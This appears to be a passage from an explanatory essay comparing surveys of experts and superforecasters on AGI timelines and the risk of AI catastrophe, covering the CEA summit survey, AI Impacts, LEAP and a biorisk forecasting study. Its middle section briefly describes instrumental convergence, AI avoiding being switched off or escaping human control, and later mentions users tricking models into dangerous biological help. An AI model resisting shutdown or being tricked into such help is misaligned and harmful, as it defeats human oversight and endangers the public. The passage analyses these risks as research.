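The Centre for Effective Altruism holds a Summit on Existential Security for leading figures in work on AI safety and other existential risks. Attendees answered a survey before the 2026 meeting, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. The organisers defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, which includes a good deal of physical work. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%.

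Respondents interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. The 25% is therefore not an estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity.

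The organisers compared each person's AGI date with their risk estimate and found a correlation of −0.25. People with earlier dates tended to give higher risks, as the second of the three tests requires. But differences in dates account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates (0.25 squared), and with 59 people the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between −0.48 and zero.

A weak correlation can still go with a large effect. The standard deviation of the risk estimates was 24 percentage points, so a respondent whose date was one standard deviation earlier than average would tend to give a risk 6 points higher (0.25 × 24). The middle half of the dates ran from 2031 to 2036, which suggests a standard deviation of about four years, and so a difference of about 1.5 points per year. At that rate, moving from the safety leaders' average date of 2034 to the AI researchers'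 2047 would lower the expected risk by about 20 points, from 34% to 14%. The researchers' actual mean in 2023 was 16%, so timing could account for the entire gap between the two groups.

This calculation is unreliable. The plausible range for the correlation allows a drop of anywhere from zero to almost 40 points, and a drop at the top of that range would make the estimate negative. The calculation also extends the trend beyond the data, since no respondent gave a date later than 2045. Most importantly, at the same 1.5 points a year, the AI researchers' mean should have risen by about 20 points when their date moved 13 years closer, but it fell by about five. Their question had no deadline, which explains some of the difference, but the relationship among safety leaders probably doesn't hold for AI researchers.

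The selection of participants may also have weakened the correlation. Nearly everyone at the summit expected AGI within 20 years, and a relationship is harder to see among people who mostly agree. If AGI dates in a wider population were three times as spread out and the relationship were otherwise the same, the correlation would be about −0.6. People may also enter the field for different reasons, some because they expect AGI very soon and others because they think it will be extremely dangerous whenever it comes. Participants with later dates would then be more worried than is usual for people with those dates, which would hide part of the relationship.

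The answers about funding suggest a possible explanation for the link. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. This fits the argument that if AGI arrives early, there will be too little time to solve alignment. It could also mean that people who expect AGI later think others will do the work in time.

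### Familiarity with safety research as a rival explanation

Severin Field's 2025 survey asked 111 AI experts how well they knew the main concepts of AI safety, which objections to the field they accepted, and how they reacted to its arguments. They fell into two broad groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent people may not be able to control. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with the concepts, which suggests that worry depends on more than how fast experts expect AI to progress. Only 21% of the respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to share some intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Yet 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

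Someone convinced by the argument for instrumental convergence has a reason to think that highly capable AI would be dangerous whether it arrives in 2030 or 2080. Learning about the argument would raise a person's estimate of conditional risk without changing how fast they expect AI to progress, making them more like the invented forecaster Cleo than like Ben. If most of the gap between safety specialists and other AI researchers came from familiarity with such arguments, the gap would remain even if everyone agreed on a date for AGI.

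Field's result doesn't show that learning the concepts causes the worry. People who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and people who find the subject silly stop early. An expert can also know an argument well and reject it, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. Measuring people's estimates before and after showing them the arguments would be a better test, though they might still change their answers because they guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

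Familiarity with the arguments could also produce a correlation between speed and risk estimates, even if neither affects the other. People who spend time among safety researchers hear both that AGI may be near and that it may be uncontrollable. If familiarity had a correlation of 0.5 with early dates and 0.5 with high risk estimates, familiarity alone would produce a correlation of 0.25 between the two (0.5 × 0.5). The correlation at the summit was also 0.25, but familiarity probably doesn't explain it, since nearly all the attendees would have known the arguments well. Familiarity more plausibly explains the gap between the attendees and AI researchers in general.

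### Who replies

The summit's organisers acknowledge that their respondents probably lean towards people who already thought these risks deserved attention. This selection can be even stronger in the audience of a public event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey at Harvard University whose first question was adapted from AI Impacts' question on extinction and disempowerment. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers. The wording differed slightly and the surveys were more than two years apart, but much of the difference must come from who chose to attend.

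Critics have made the same complaint about AI Impacts. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the 2023 survey in the context of effective altruism, which critics say distracts from discrimination, loss of privacy and other harms that AI already causes by focusing on speculative futures. The survey's connections don't make its figures wrong, but its low response rate could bias them. Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and the 5% would be too high if worried researchers were more likely to reply.

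In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*, Grace argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method, perhaps partly because her own account of the 2022 survey was so brief. One source of confusion is that far fewer people answered each risk question than took the survey. Grace and colleagues gave many questions only to random subsets of respondents to keep the survey short, so the others hadn't refused to answer, and each subset should resemble the whole sample. They also offered payment and revealed little about the content in advance, which made it harder for people's views on extinction to influence whether they took part. Most of the groups they could compare, such as researchers at different career stages, replied at similar rates. This is reassuring, but nobody can measure how worried the 85% who didn't reply were.

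Self-selection affects the average risk estimate more than the correlation between the expected speed of AI progress and risk. If worried people were twice as likely to reply, whatever date they expected, the average would be too high but the correlation might change little. The correlation would be misleading if the chance of replying depended on a combination of date and worry, for instance if people who expected distant dates replied only when they were worried.

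### Different answers to nearly the same question

Wording is a bigger problem for timelines. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others about "full automation of labour", when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. The two should arrive at about the same time, since an occupation is made up of tasks, but the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations, 69 years later.

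Grace and colleagues don't know why people gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job likely to be among the last that machines could do. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, their own field. Thinking through hard cases may have led them to give later dates.

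A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents gave the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance. The others gave its probability by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For high-level machine intelligence, people who gave the year expected a 50% chance within 17 years, and people who gave the probability expected one within 34. AI Impacts does not know which form is more accurate and gives them equal weight. Respondents to the second form were not asked about dates beyond about 2073, so their later forecasts come from the fitted curve.

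The risk answers were inconsistent too. AI Impacts asked a separate group for the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. Their median was 10%, twice the median for AI causing the same outcomes in any way. Loss of control can't be the more likely of the two, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause those outcomes. The wording probably made it seem more likely by bringing a particular story to mind. DailyAI quotes AI Impacts as calling the answers to its four risk questions consistent, which is reasonable in the sense that every median was at least 5%. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

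Grace deals with these effects by assigning the question versions at random and publishing the differences in answers, so readers can see how much the wording matters. The trend between rounds is also more reliable than any single date, since the questions stayed nearly identical. In 2023, even the later of the two dates for high-level machine intelligence, 34 years away, was earlier than the combined forecast from 2022.

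Anyone correlating the researchers' dates with their risk estimates would have to compare people who answered the same versions of the questionnaire. Otherwise, some of the variation in dates would come from differences between versions rather than from beliefs about how fast AI will progress. If half of the variation came from those differences, a true correlation of −0.5 would appear as about −0.35.

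## A monthly panel that forecasts both progress and catastrophe

AI Impacts surveys a new sample of researchers in each round, so a change in the average answer need not mean that anyone changed their mind. For LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people about once a month, and it plans to run the panel for three years. As in the XPT, it asks experts and superforecasters the same questions about progress and catastrophe. By spring 2026, the two groups had almost the same expectations of how far and how soon AI would develop. If they disagreed about risk in 2022 mainly because they disagreed about the speed of AI progress, their risk estimates should now be close too.

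### Who answers

The panel began with 339 experts, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public group had been active participants in earlier research, and the institute weights their answers to match the US population. Each survey, or wave, has a theme, such as robotics, work or security. Participants often give a range as well as a central forecast, and they explain their reasoning in writing. Experts and superforecasters wrote more than 600,000 words of explanation in the first three waves.

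LEAP's experts are a broader group than the XPT's AI experts, who numbered about 30. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), a report on AI in science, counts 277 experts. Of these, 97 worked at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry. An economist who studies AI and wages counts as an expert in LEAP, but may never have thought much about how people could lose control of an AI system.

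About two thirds of the experts and superforecasters who joined the panel, 264 people, completed both Wave 1 in summer 2025 and Wave 8 the following spring. New members can't account for changes in this group's forecasts, but the people who left may have changed their views differently.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Murphy and colleagues wrote slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for the state of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It can write a literature review as well as a good doctoral student can, and it can plan and book a family holiday. Robots make coffee and load the dishwasher in some homes, though more slowly than people do. Scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from humans.

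In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms every human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. All three scenarios describe what AI can do, regardless of how many people use it. An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a 2025 professional and costs no more than that professional's salary for the same time.

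Critics objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious, and that panellists had no way to say they expected less. One of the report's authors replied that panellists were choosing the scenario that matched best, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Some panellists made the opposite complaint, that the slow scenario had already happened.

Those panellists' forecasts for software were only slightly early. Judging by METR's result for Mythos in May 2026, AI could by then probably do eight-hour tasks at least half the time. Freelance jobs are messier than METR's tasks, and household robots were further behind. Even so, anyone who assumed slow progress by 2030 in a survey that month had to imagine AI barely improving at software for four years. The slow scenario is now closer to a stall than to a cautious forecast, which affects how to read the panel's risk estimates.

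### A vote reported as a probability

In Wave 1, the institute asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. The average expert gave 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. The institute at first reported these figures as the scenarios' probabilities.

A share of votes differs from a probability. Suppose Gita is sure that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed and that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid". Hugo thinks there is a 25% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will choose "rapid", and a 75% chance that nobody will. Both answer 25% if Hugo reports his average, even though only Hugo thinks a majority might choose "rapid". If he instead reported the single most likely result, he would answer 0%.

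The two quantities are equal only if panellists in 2030 all agree on which scenario happened. Panellists disagreed in 2025 about what AI could already do, so such agreement seems unlikely.

The institute asked the question this way because it can count votes and reward people whose forecasts prove accurate, whereas nobody can objectively check whether AI progress was "rapid". One of the report's authors defended the method on these grounds, and argued that the answers could still serve as probabilities that each scenario would be the best match.

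The Forecasting Research Institute nevertheless changed its wording. A note under its *Introducing LEAP* credits the blogger titotal, who published a detailed account of the error and told the institute about it. In the corrected version, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes on his technology blog, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say the world is closest to the rapid scenario.

The correction affects only the estimates of how likely each of the three scenarios is. LEAP's forecasts of benchmark scores don't depend on those estimates. Its estimates of risk under slow or rapid progress don't either, because a person can say how dangerous a scenario would be without saying how likely it is. The risk estimates do depend on how people imagine the scenarios, and the new wording didn't make the scenarios clearer.

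The error matters here because the formula for a person's overall risk requires their beliefs about how fast AI will progress. The scenario figures are at best a rough substitute for those beliefs, although they look like the same thing. LEAP has other measures of what its panellists expect.

### Agreement about AI's impact

*Introducing LEAP* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports that where experts and superforecasters differed in the first three waves, experts usually expected more progress. In a typical example, the median forecast for AI's share of US electricity use in 2040 was 12% among experts and 10% among superforecasters. Drug discovery was an exception. Superforecasters expected drugs discovered with AI to make up 45% of the sales of recently approved drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

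Forecasts vary much more within each group than between the groups. The median expert and median superforecaster differed by 2 percentage points on the share of US electricity AI would use in 2040, while a quarter of experts expected a share above 20%. It is therefore hard to predict how much progress someone expects from whether they are an expert or a superforecaster.

The clearest evidence that the groups' views have moved closer comes from a question the Forecasting Research Institute asked twice. It used a ten-level scale, devised by the election forecaster Nate Silver, of how much a technology changes society. Credit cards are at level 7 (technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10. Panellists said how likely AI was to reach each level by 2040. The table gives the institute's averages for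 people who answered both times.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts' and superforecasters' forecasts fell from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level in nine months. In 2025, superforecasters most often rated the level of credit cards as most likely. By 2026, they most often chose the level of electricity. Superforecasters' larger change fits Todd's finding that they had underestimated recent progress more than experts had, and so had more to correct. Fifteen percent of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level, but 11% lowered it by as much.

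The average levels don't hide much disagreement about extreme outcomes, which matter most for catastrophe. Experts gave AI a 24% chance of being at level 9 in 2040 and an 11% chance of being at level 10. Superforecasters gave 23% and 8.5%. If AI could cause a catastrophe only at these two levels, and both groups thought those levels equally dangerous, the experts' estimate of risk would be 1.1 times the superforecasters' (35 ÷ 31.5). If only level 10 were dangerous, it would be 1.3 times. In the XPT, the experts' estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 was almost six times the superforecasters'.

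This agreement is more informative than agreement on a benchmark would be, because Silver's scale measures AI's effect on society. That is close to economic growth, one of the subjects on which the XPT's groups disagreed most. But the agreement only covers the period to 2040, and someone who expects AI to matter about as much as electricity by then could hold almost any view about the following 60 years.

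### When the panel expects AGI

Wave 8 also included a question about AGI, which the Forecasting Research Institute defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. First, in every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Second, running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

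Panellists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year they expected this, assuming it happened. Because the question specifies a majority, it avoids the confusion in the scenario question, where Gita and Hugo could give the same answer for different reasons.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. On the same assumption, experts gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

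These dates are easy to misread because they leave out the 20% chance that AGI won't arrive this century. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, gives it a 40% chance overall of arriving by 2050. Their overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which is in about 2057 on the experts' figures. The correction is the same size for both groups, so the gap between them stays at roughly three years.

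Superforecasters seem to expect AGI much sooner than they did at the time of the XPT. In the survey after that tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. LEAP's median superforecaster gives about 40% by 2047. Part of the difference comes from the earlier definition of AGI, which also covered physical work, and the two groups of superforecasters may not be the same people. Superforecasters had been the group most doubtful about AGI, but they now expect it slightly sooner than the experts do.

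Other questions show the same pattern. In Wave 5, superforecasters expected AI to beat top human forecasters by 2028, earlier than the other groups did. Good Judgment objects that the institute's summary left out much of what superforecasters had said about this result. Its objection is mostly about how much such a victory would mean, rather than when it would happen.

### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

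Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, just after the questions on AGI and societal impact. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of a catastrophe directly caused by AI, using the same threshold as the XPT. It first published the experts' medians under the slow and rapid scenarios, and later their medians without assuming any scenario. The table compares these with the XPT figures that Hadshar reports.

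| Forecasters and assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, nothing assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress by 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts' estimate of the risk for 2030 is about 12 times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. For 2050 and 2100, it is five times as high. Few other results support the speed explanation so directly. Respondents to AI Impacts' surveys had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would arrive eventually, so their steady 5% is weaker evidence against that explanation than it seemed. LEAP's slow scenario leaves room for AGI to arrive very late or never, which alone would lower the risk.

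A delay in dangerous AI could not easily explain the whole drop in risk by 2100, from 10% in the rapid scenario to 2% in the slow one. If dangerous AI carried the same small risk every year and arrived in 2030 in the rapid scenario, it would have to arrive in about 2087 in the slow one to produce that drop. Most of the panel expects AGI well before then. Many experts therefore probably think that AI is more dangerous if it comes quickly, or that a few years of slow progress would make AGI this century much less likely.

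At first sight, the table also seems to explain the disagreement in the XPT. For 2050 and 2100, the medians under slow progress are close to those of the XPT's superforecasters, and the medians under rapid progress are close to those of its AI experts. It looks as if the two groups in 2022 agreed on how dangerous AI would be at a given pace of progress and only expected different paces.

That would work only if each group had been nearly certain. The LEAP figures allow a rough calculation of how much risk estimates change when people are less sure. If we treat the scenario votes as probabilities despite the problem with them, then 28% × 2% + 49% × *m* + 23% × 10% = 5%, where *m* is the risk by 2100 under moderate progress. This gives an *m* of about 4.4%, plausibly between the figures for slow and rapid. Now take two groups that accept all these conditional risks but disagree sharply about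 speed:

| Invented group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects slow progress | 48% | 49% | 3% | 3.4% |
| Expects rapid progress | 8% | 49% | 43% | 6.6% |

The two groups differ by 40 percentage points on the chance of rapid progress, but one group's risk estimate is less than twice the other's, a much smaller gap than in the XPT. The calculation combines averages with medians from different people, so the exact figures mean little. But however these scenarios are weighted, the overall risk stays between 2% and 10%.

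The fivefold difference may not be entirely due to speed. The institute says it can only partly identify the additional risk from rapid progress using the scenarios. Someone who assumes rapid progress may also imagine conditions that would produce it, such as fierce competition between companies or countries and little regulation. Some of the extra risk would then come from the competition, and slowing AI down without reducing that competition would help less than the figures suggest.

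The speed of AI progress makes much less difference to the experts' forecasts of ordinary harm. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, which is about 50% more. The fivefold increase in catastrophic risk therefore can't be explained just by experts expecting more of every kind of harm when AI improves faster.

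The experts also seem to think that rapid AI progress would leave the risk of catastrophe from other causes about the same. Without assuming any particular pace of progress, they put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 10%, with AI accounting for 5 percentage points. Assuming rapid progress, they put it at 15%, with AI accounting for 10 points. That leaves about 5 points for other causes in both cases. Subtracting one median from another is only approximate, but the experts' answers about slow progress, where AI accounts for roughly 30% of the total, imply much the same. In a later wave, they expected rapid AI progress to reduce deaths from malaria and tuberculosis, but they apparently don't expect it to make a nuclear war or a natural pandemic much less likely.

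### Reasons for high and low estimates

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of their explanations, panellists who gave high estimates of the risk and those who gave low ones both thought that faster AI progress raises it, because governments and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether any disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and lead governments to require protective measures.

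This disagreement has little to do with the speed of AI progress. Two people can both assume rapid progress and expect serious accidents, but disagree about whether governments will respond in time. Ann and Cleo, the invented forecasters, similarly agreed about speed but disagreed about how dangerous each scenario was.

Panellists do expect smaller disasters. The institute asked about an event in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. If one happens by then, both groups give even odds that it will happen by 2035. Panellists most often expected cyberattacks and mistakes by AI systems that run critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Fewer expected transport accidents or deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

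It is harder to say whether such an event would lead to effective rules. The median expert and superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Those who expected a restriction early pointed out that Anthropic had voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, which suggested that AI was already dangerous enough to justify one. Others thought that such restraint by companies would make government action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

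Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count, because Anthropic had already released both models. It shows that a government can act quickly against a particular model, which gives the optimists some support. But limiting who may use a model is much easier than preventing a company from losing control of one it is still developing.

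Panellists also disagreed about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. Some thought AI was becoming so involved in every kind of danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine, so they attributed most of the total risk to AI. Others treated nuclear war and pandemics as separate dangers. Suppose two forecasters both see a 4% chance of an engineered pandemic in which the attackers used AI to design the virus. If one counts it as AI risk and the other as biological risk, their AI estimates will differ by 4 percentage points even though they expect the same events. The question requires AI to be the direct cause, which reduces this problem, but people can still disagree about what "direct" means.

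### Whether a gap in risk remains

Experts and superforecasters now largely agree about speed, so comparing their estimates of catastrophe would be a strong test of the speed explanation. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of Wave 9 gives median estimates of catastrophe only for experts, and it doesn't give the spread within either group. It therefore doesn't show whether the gap between the groups has closed.

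If superforecasters share the experts' expectations of progress and their estimates of how dangerous a given level of AI would be, their median risk of AI catastrophe by 2100 should be near 5%, more than twice the XPT superforecasters' figure. If it is still near 2%, the difference can hardly come from expectations about AGI dates or AI's impact by 2040, because the two groups barely differ on either. Superforecasters would have to think a given level of AI is less dangerous than experts do, or disagree with them about what happens after AGI.

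A small gap would be harder to interpret, because LEAP's experts are less worried than the XPT's were. Their 5% for AI catastrophe is less than half of the 12% the XPT's AI experts gave, and their 10% for catastrophe from any cause is close to the 9% the XPT's superforecasters gave. They also don't seem to expect explosive economic growth. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and gives a one-in-ten chance that they grow by at least 10%. The XPT's AI experts gave a 25% chance of world growth above 15% in some year this century. The questions differ, but the institute may have narrowed the gap between the groups just by recruiting more conventional experts.

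The forecasts that both groups did publish give only hints. Superforecasters think an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage is slightly more likely than experts do, so they can't be dismissing AI's dangers in general. But a catastrophe would kill more than 800 million people, and in the XPT the two groups were further apart on extinction than on catastrophe. The two groups could easily agree about smaller disasters and still disagree about the worst outcomes. Superforecasters are also more optimistic overall, with about 70% expecting AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of experts.

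In the survey on AI's benefits, experts forecast 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. Superforecasters also expected fewer deaths with rapid progress, but the difference between their two forecasts was smaller. If the speed of progress also affects their estimates of catastrophe less than it affects experts', then coming to expect faster AI progress since 2022 would not have made them much more worried. However, disease is very different from losing control of AI, and forecasts of deaths from disease depend heavily on poverty and health systems.

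LEAP could also test the link without comparing groups. Many of the same people have forecast both AI's impact and the chance of catastrophe, so the institute could check whether those who raised their impact forecasts the most between 2025 and 2026 also give the highest risk. A better test would be to ask the catastrophe question again and see whose estimates rise. Wave 9 closed three months before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem within days, which is close to the rapid scenario's description of years of research done in days. If this convinced an expert that progress would be rapid, and they kept the median expert's view of the danger, they would now put catastrophe by 2100 at 10% instead of 5%.

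## Risk forecasts that assume a given capability result

LEAP's experts estimated a higher risk of catastrophe under rapid progress than under slow progress, but the rapid scenario combined many abilities, so panellists could picture it differently. Researchers can instead ask people to assume one measurable result, such as AI matching expert virologists on a particular test. This leaves less to interpret, and once AI achieves the result, anyone can look up how much risk the forecasters thought it would bring. Since 2025, researchers have tried this for the automation of AI research, human-caused epidemics, and AI catastrophe as a whole.

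### Automated AI research

*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast, and what would follow if it did. The experts had either done technical research on AI or had experience forecasting its progress. METR acknowledges that the experts don't represent AI specialists in general.

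The study measured progress in "effective compute", which combines the amount of calculation used to train an AI system (its compute) with the efficiency of its algorithms. If a new system uses twice as much compute as an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. More exactly, this growth is the factor by which developers would have had to increase compute to match the new system with the old algorithms, given about three months to adapt to the larger scale.

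Under this definition, someone has to judge when two systems perform equally well. Earlier researchers often compared how well systems predicted text, but this misses improvements from later stages of training, such as the ability to reason through a problem. The pilot's participants instead had to imagine a panel of experts testing the systems and judging their relative economic value.

The main question was whether, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Because growth compounds, this would require cubing the yearly growth factor rather than tripling it. For example, if effective compute had grown tenfold a year, it would have grown a millionfold in six years, and matching that in two years would require thousandfold growth each year.

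The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When they assumed that AI would do better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. The gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5 because the superforecasters raised their estimate. METR concludes that finding out whether AI can do such projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration.

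Other assumptions did not bring the groups closer to agreement. Both thought they would learn little from a score above human level on RE-Bench, a set of day-long machine-learning problems, because many of them already expected AI to achieve one by 2027. A result that people expect can't change their estimates much. Someone who gives the result an 80% chance and acceleration an 8% chance can give acceleration at most a 10% chance if the result occurs (8 ÷ 0.8), even if they think acceleration is impossible without it. By the same rule, someone whose estimate of acceleration rose from 8% to 18% on the assumption that AI succeeds at the month-long projects can't have given that success more than a 44% chance.

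Some participants also doubted that RE-Bench measures the right skills. One noted that it has a small, fixed set of tasks, so developers would train AI for the test, perhaps without meaning to. Another thought it left out novelty and open-ended planning, which matter a great deal in research.

The groups disagreed more when they assumed that a panel of experts had agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Under that assumption, the expert forecasters thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. This is odd, because an AI that could replace researchers should be able to do their month-long projects. The sceptics may have distrusted the panel or thought that something other than a lack of researchers, such as a shortage of chips, would limit progress. Neither group thought the growth of physical compute was likely to speed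 up much. They thought any acceleration would most likely come from improvements made after a system's initial training.

Participants also estimated the probability of four extreme events that METR and the institute had chosen as signs of upheaval. The events included a doubling or halving of the world's energy use in one year, and disasters on the scale of Covid-19. For every event, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%.

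Different expectations about speed can explain only a small part of this gap. If the events could happen only after a threefold acceleration, and both groups thought acceleration equally dangerous, the experts' estimates would be 2.5 times the superforecasters' (20 ÷ 8). That leaves a factor of more than 14 unexplained. The gap also remained when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Both raised their estimates by similar proportions, so the difference in percentage points grew.

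This counts against the speed explanation, but the two groups may have imagined different things. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to change energy use enormously. The superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether it meant AGI. They also doubted that AGI would cause such changes, citing technical and physical barriers and human intervention. So part of the remaining gap could still come from disagreement about how capable AI would be. Asking everyone to assume AGI, precisely defined, would have shown how large that part was.

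The choice of events probably widened the gap too. Doubling the world's energy use in a year would require adding as much energy supply in 12 months as the world has built in its entire history. A superforecaster could rule that out on engineering grounds and still worry that AI might kill people. A disaster on the scale of Covid-19 is more relevant to AI catastrophe, but Covid-19 killed well under 1% of humanity.

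With so few participants, one or two people can change a median. METR warns that some of its figures are fragile because answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. The 20.5% and 18% figures could easily be close partly by luck. Luck is less likely to explain a 36-fold gap on all four events, although the same 18 people answered all four questions.

### A virology test and the risk of an epidemic

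*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) examined how large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, might help people cause epidemics. The Forecasting Research Institute summarises the results in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The study's participants were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

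Participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They first assumed nothing about AI, then considered 13 scenarios in which LLMs had achieved a particular result by early 2026. In one scenario, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions about how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% in that scenario, compared with 0.3% with nothing assumed about AI. Some other scenarios raised the estimated risk by about as much.

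The superforecasters' answers were similar, unlike in METR's pilot, so they don't reject every argument that more capable AI is more dangerous. This argument requires only that AI helps someone make a virus they couldn't have made alone, not that it escapes human control or transforms the economy. Natural epidemics have often killed more than 100,000 people, but an AI catastrophe would have to kill about 8,000 times that number. The two groups may agree about harms that resemble past events and disagree about harms that don't, as the XPT results also suggested.

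Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. But the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also achieved another of the 13 results, performing strongly on long written questions about creating biological threats. Like the XPT's participants, these forecasters had greatly underestimated AI progress, though most of them specialised in biology rather than AI.

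Someone who puts the risk for 2028 at 0.3% overall, and at 1.5% if AI matches the virologists by early 2026, can't give AI more than a 20% chance of matching them by then (0.3 ÷ 1.5). These forecasters did think it unlikely so soon, so their answers were consistent. Once AI matched the virologists, their answers implied a risk of 1.5% for 2028. If the risk stayed at that level every year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade would be 14%, compared with 3% at 0.3% a year.

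However, the forecasters might not have accepted the higher figure. When AI passes a test years earlier than expected, people can conclude either that AI is more capable than they thought or that the test was easier. An AI that can answer written questions about failed experiments may still be unable to guide a beginner through a real experiment.

The experts' other answers also suggest that the 1.5% is imprecise. When they assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus, their median estimate was 1.25%, slightly lower than for the test result. Giving so many people the ability to make a virus seems at least as dangerous as AI doing well on a test, so a difference of this size is probably noise.

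The experts thought that safeguards would remove most of the extra risk in the influenza scenario. Their median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, close to the original 0.3%, when they assumed that AI companies stopped users from tricking models into giving dangerous help and that the law required companies selling synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and orders. Two people could expect the same AI in 2028 and still differ threefold in their risk estimates because only one expected these safeguards. If the same is true of larger disasters, experts and superforecasters could agree about AI progress but disagree about risk because they expect different things from companies and governments.

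### AI models' forecasts of catastrophe

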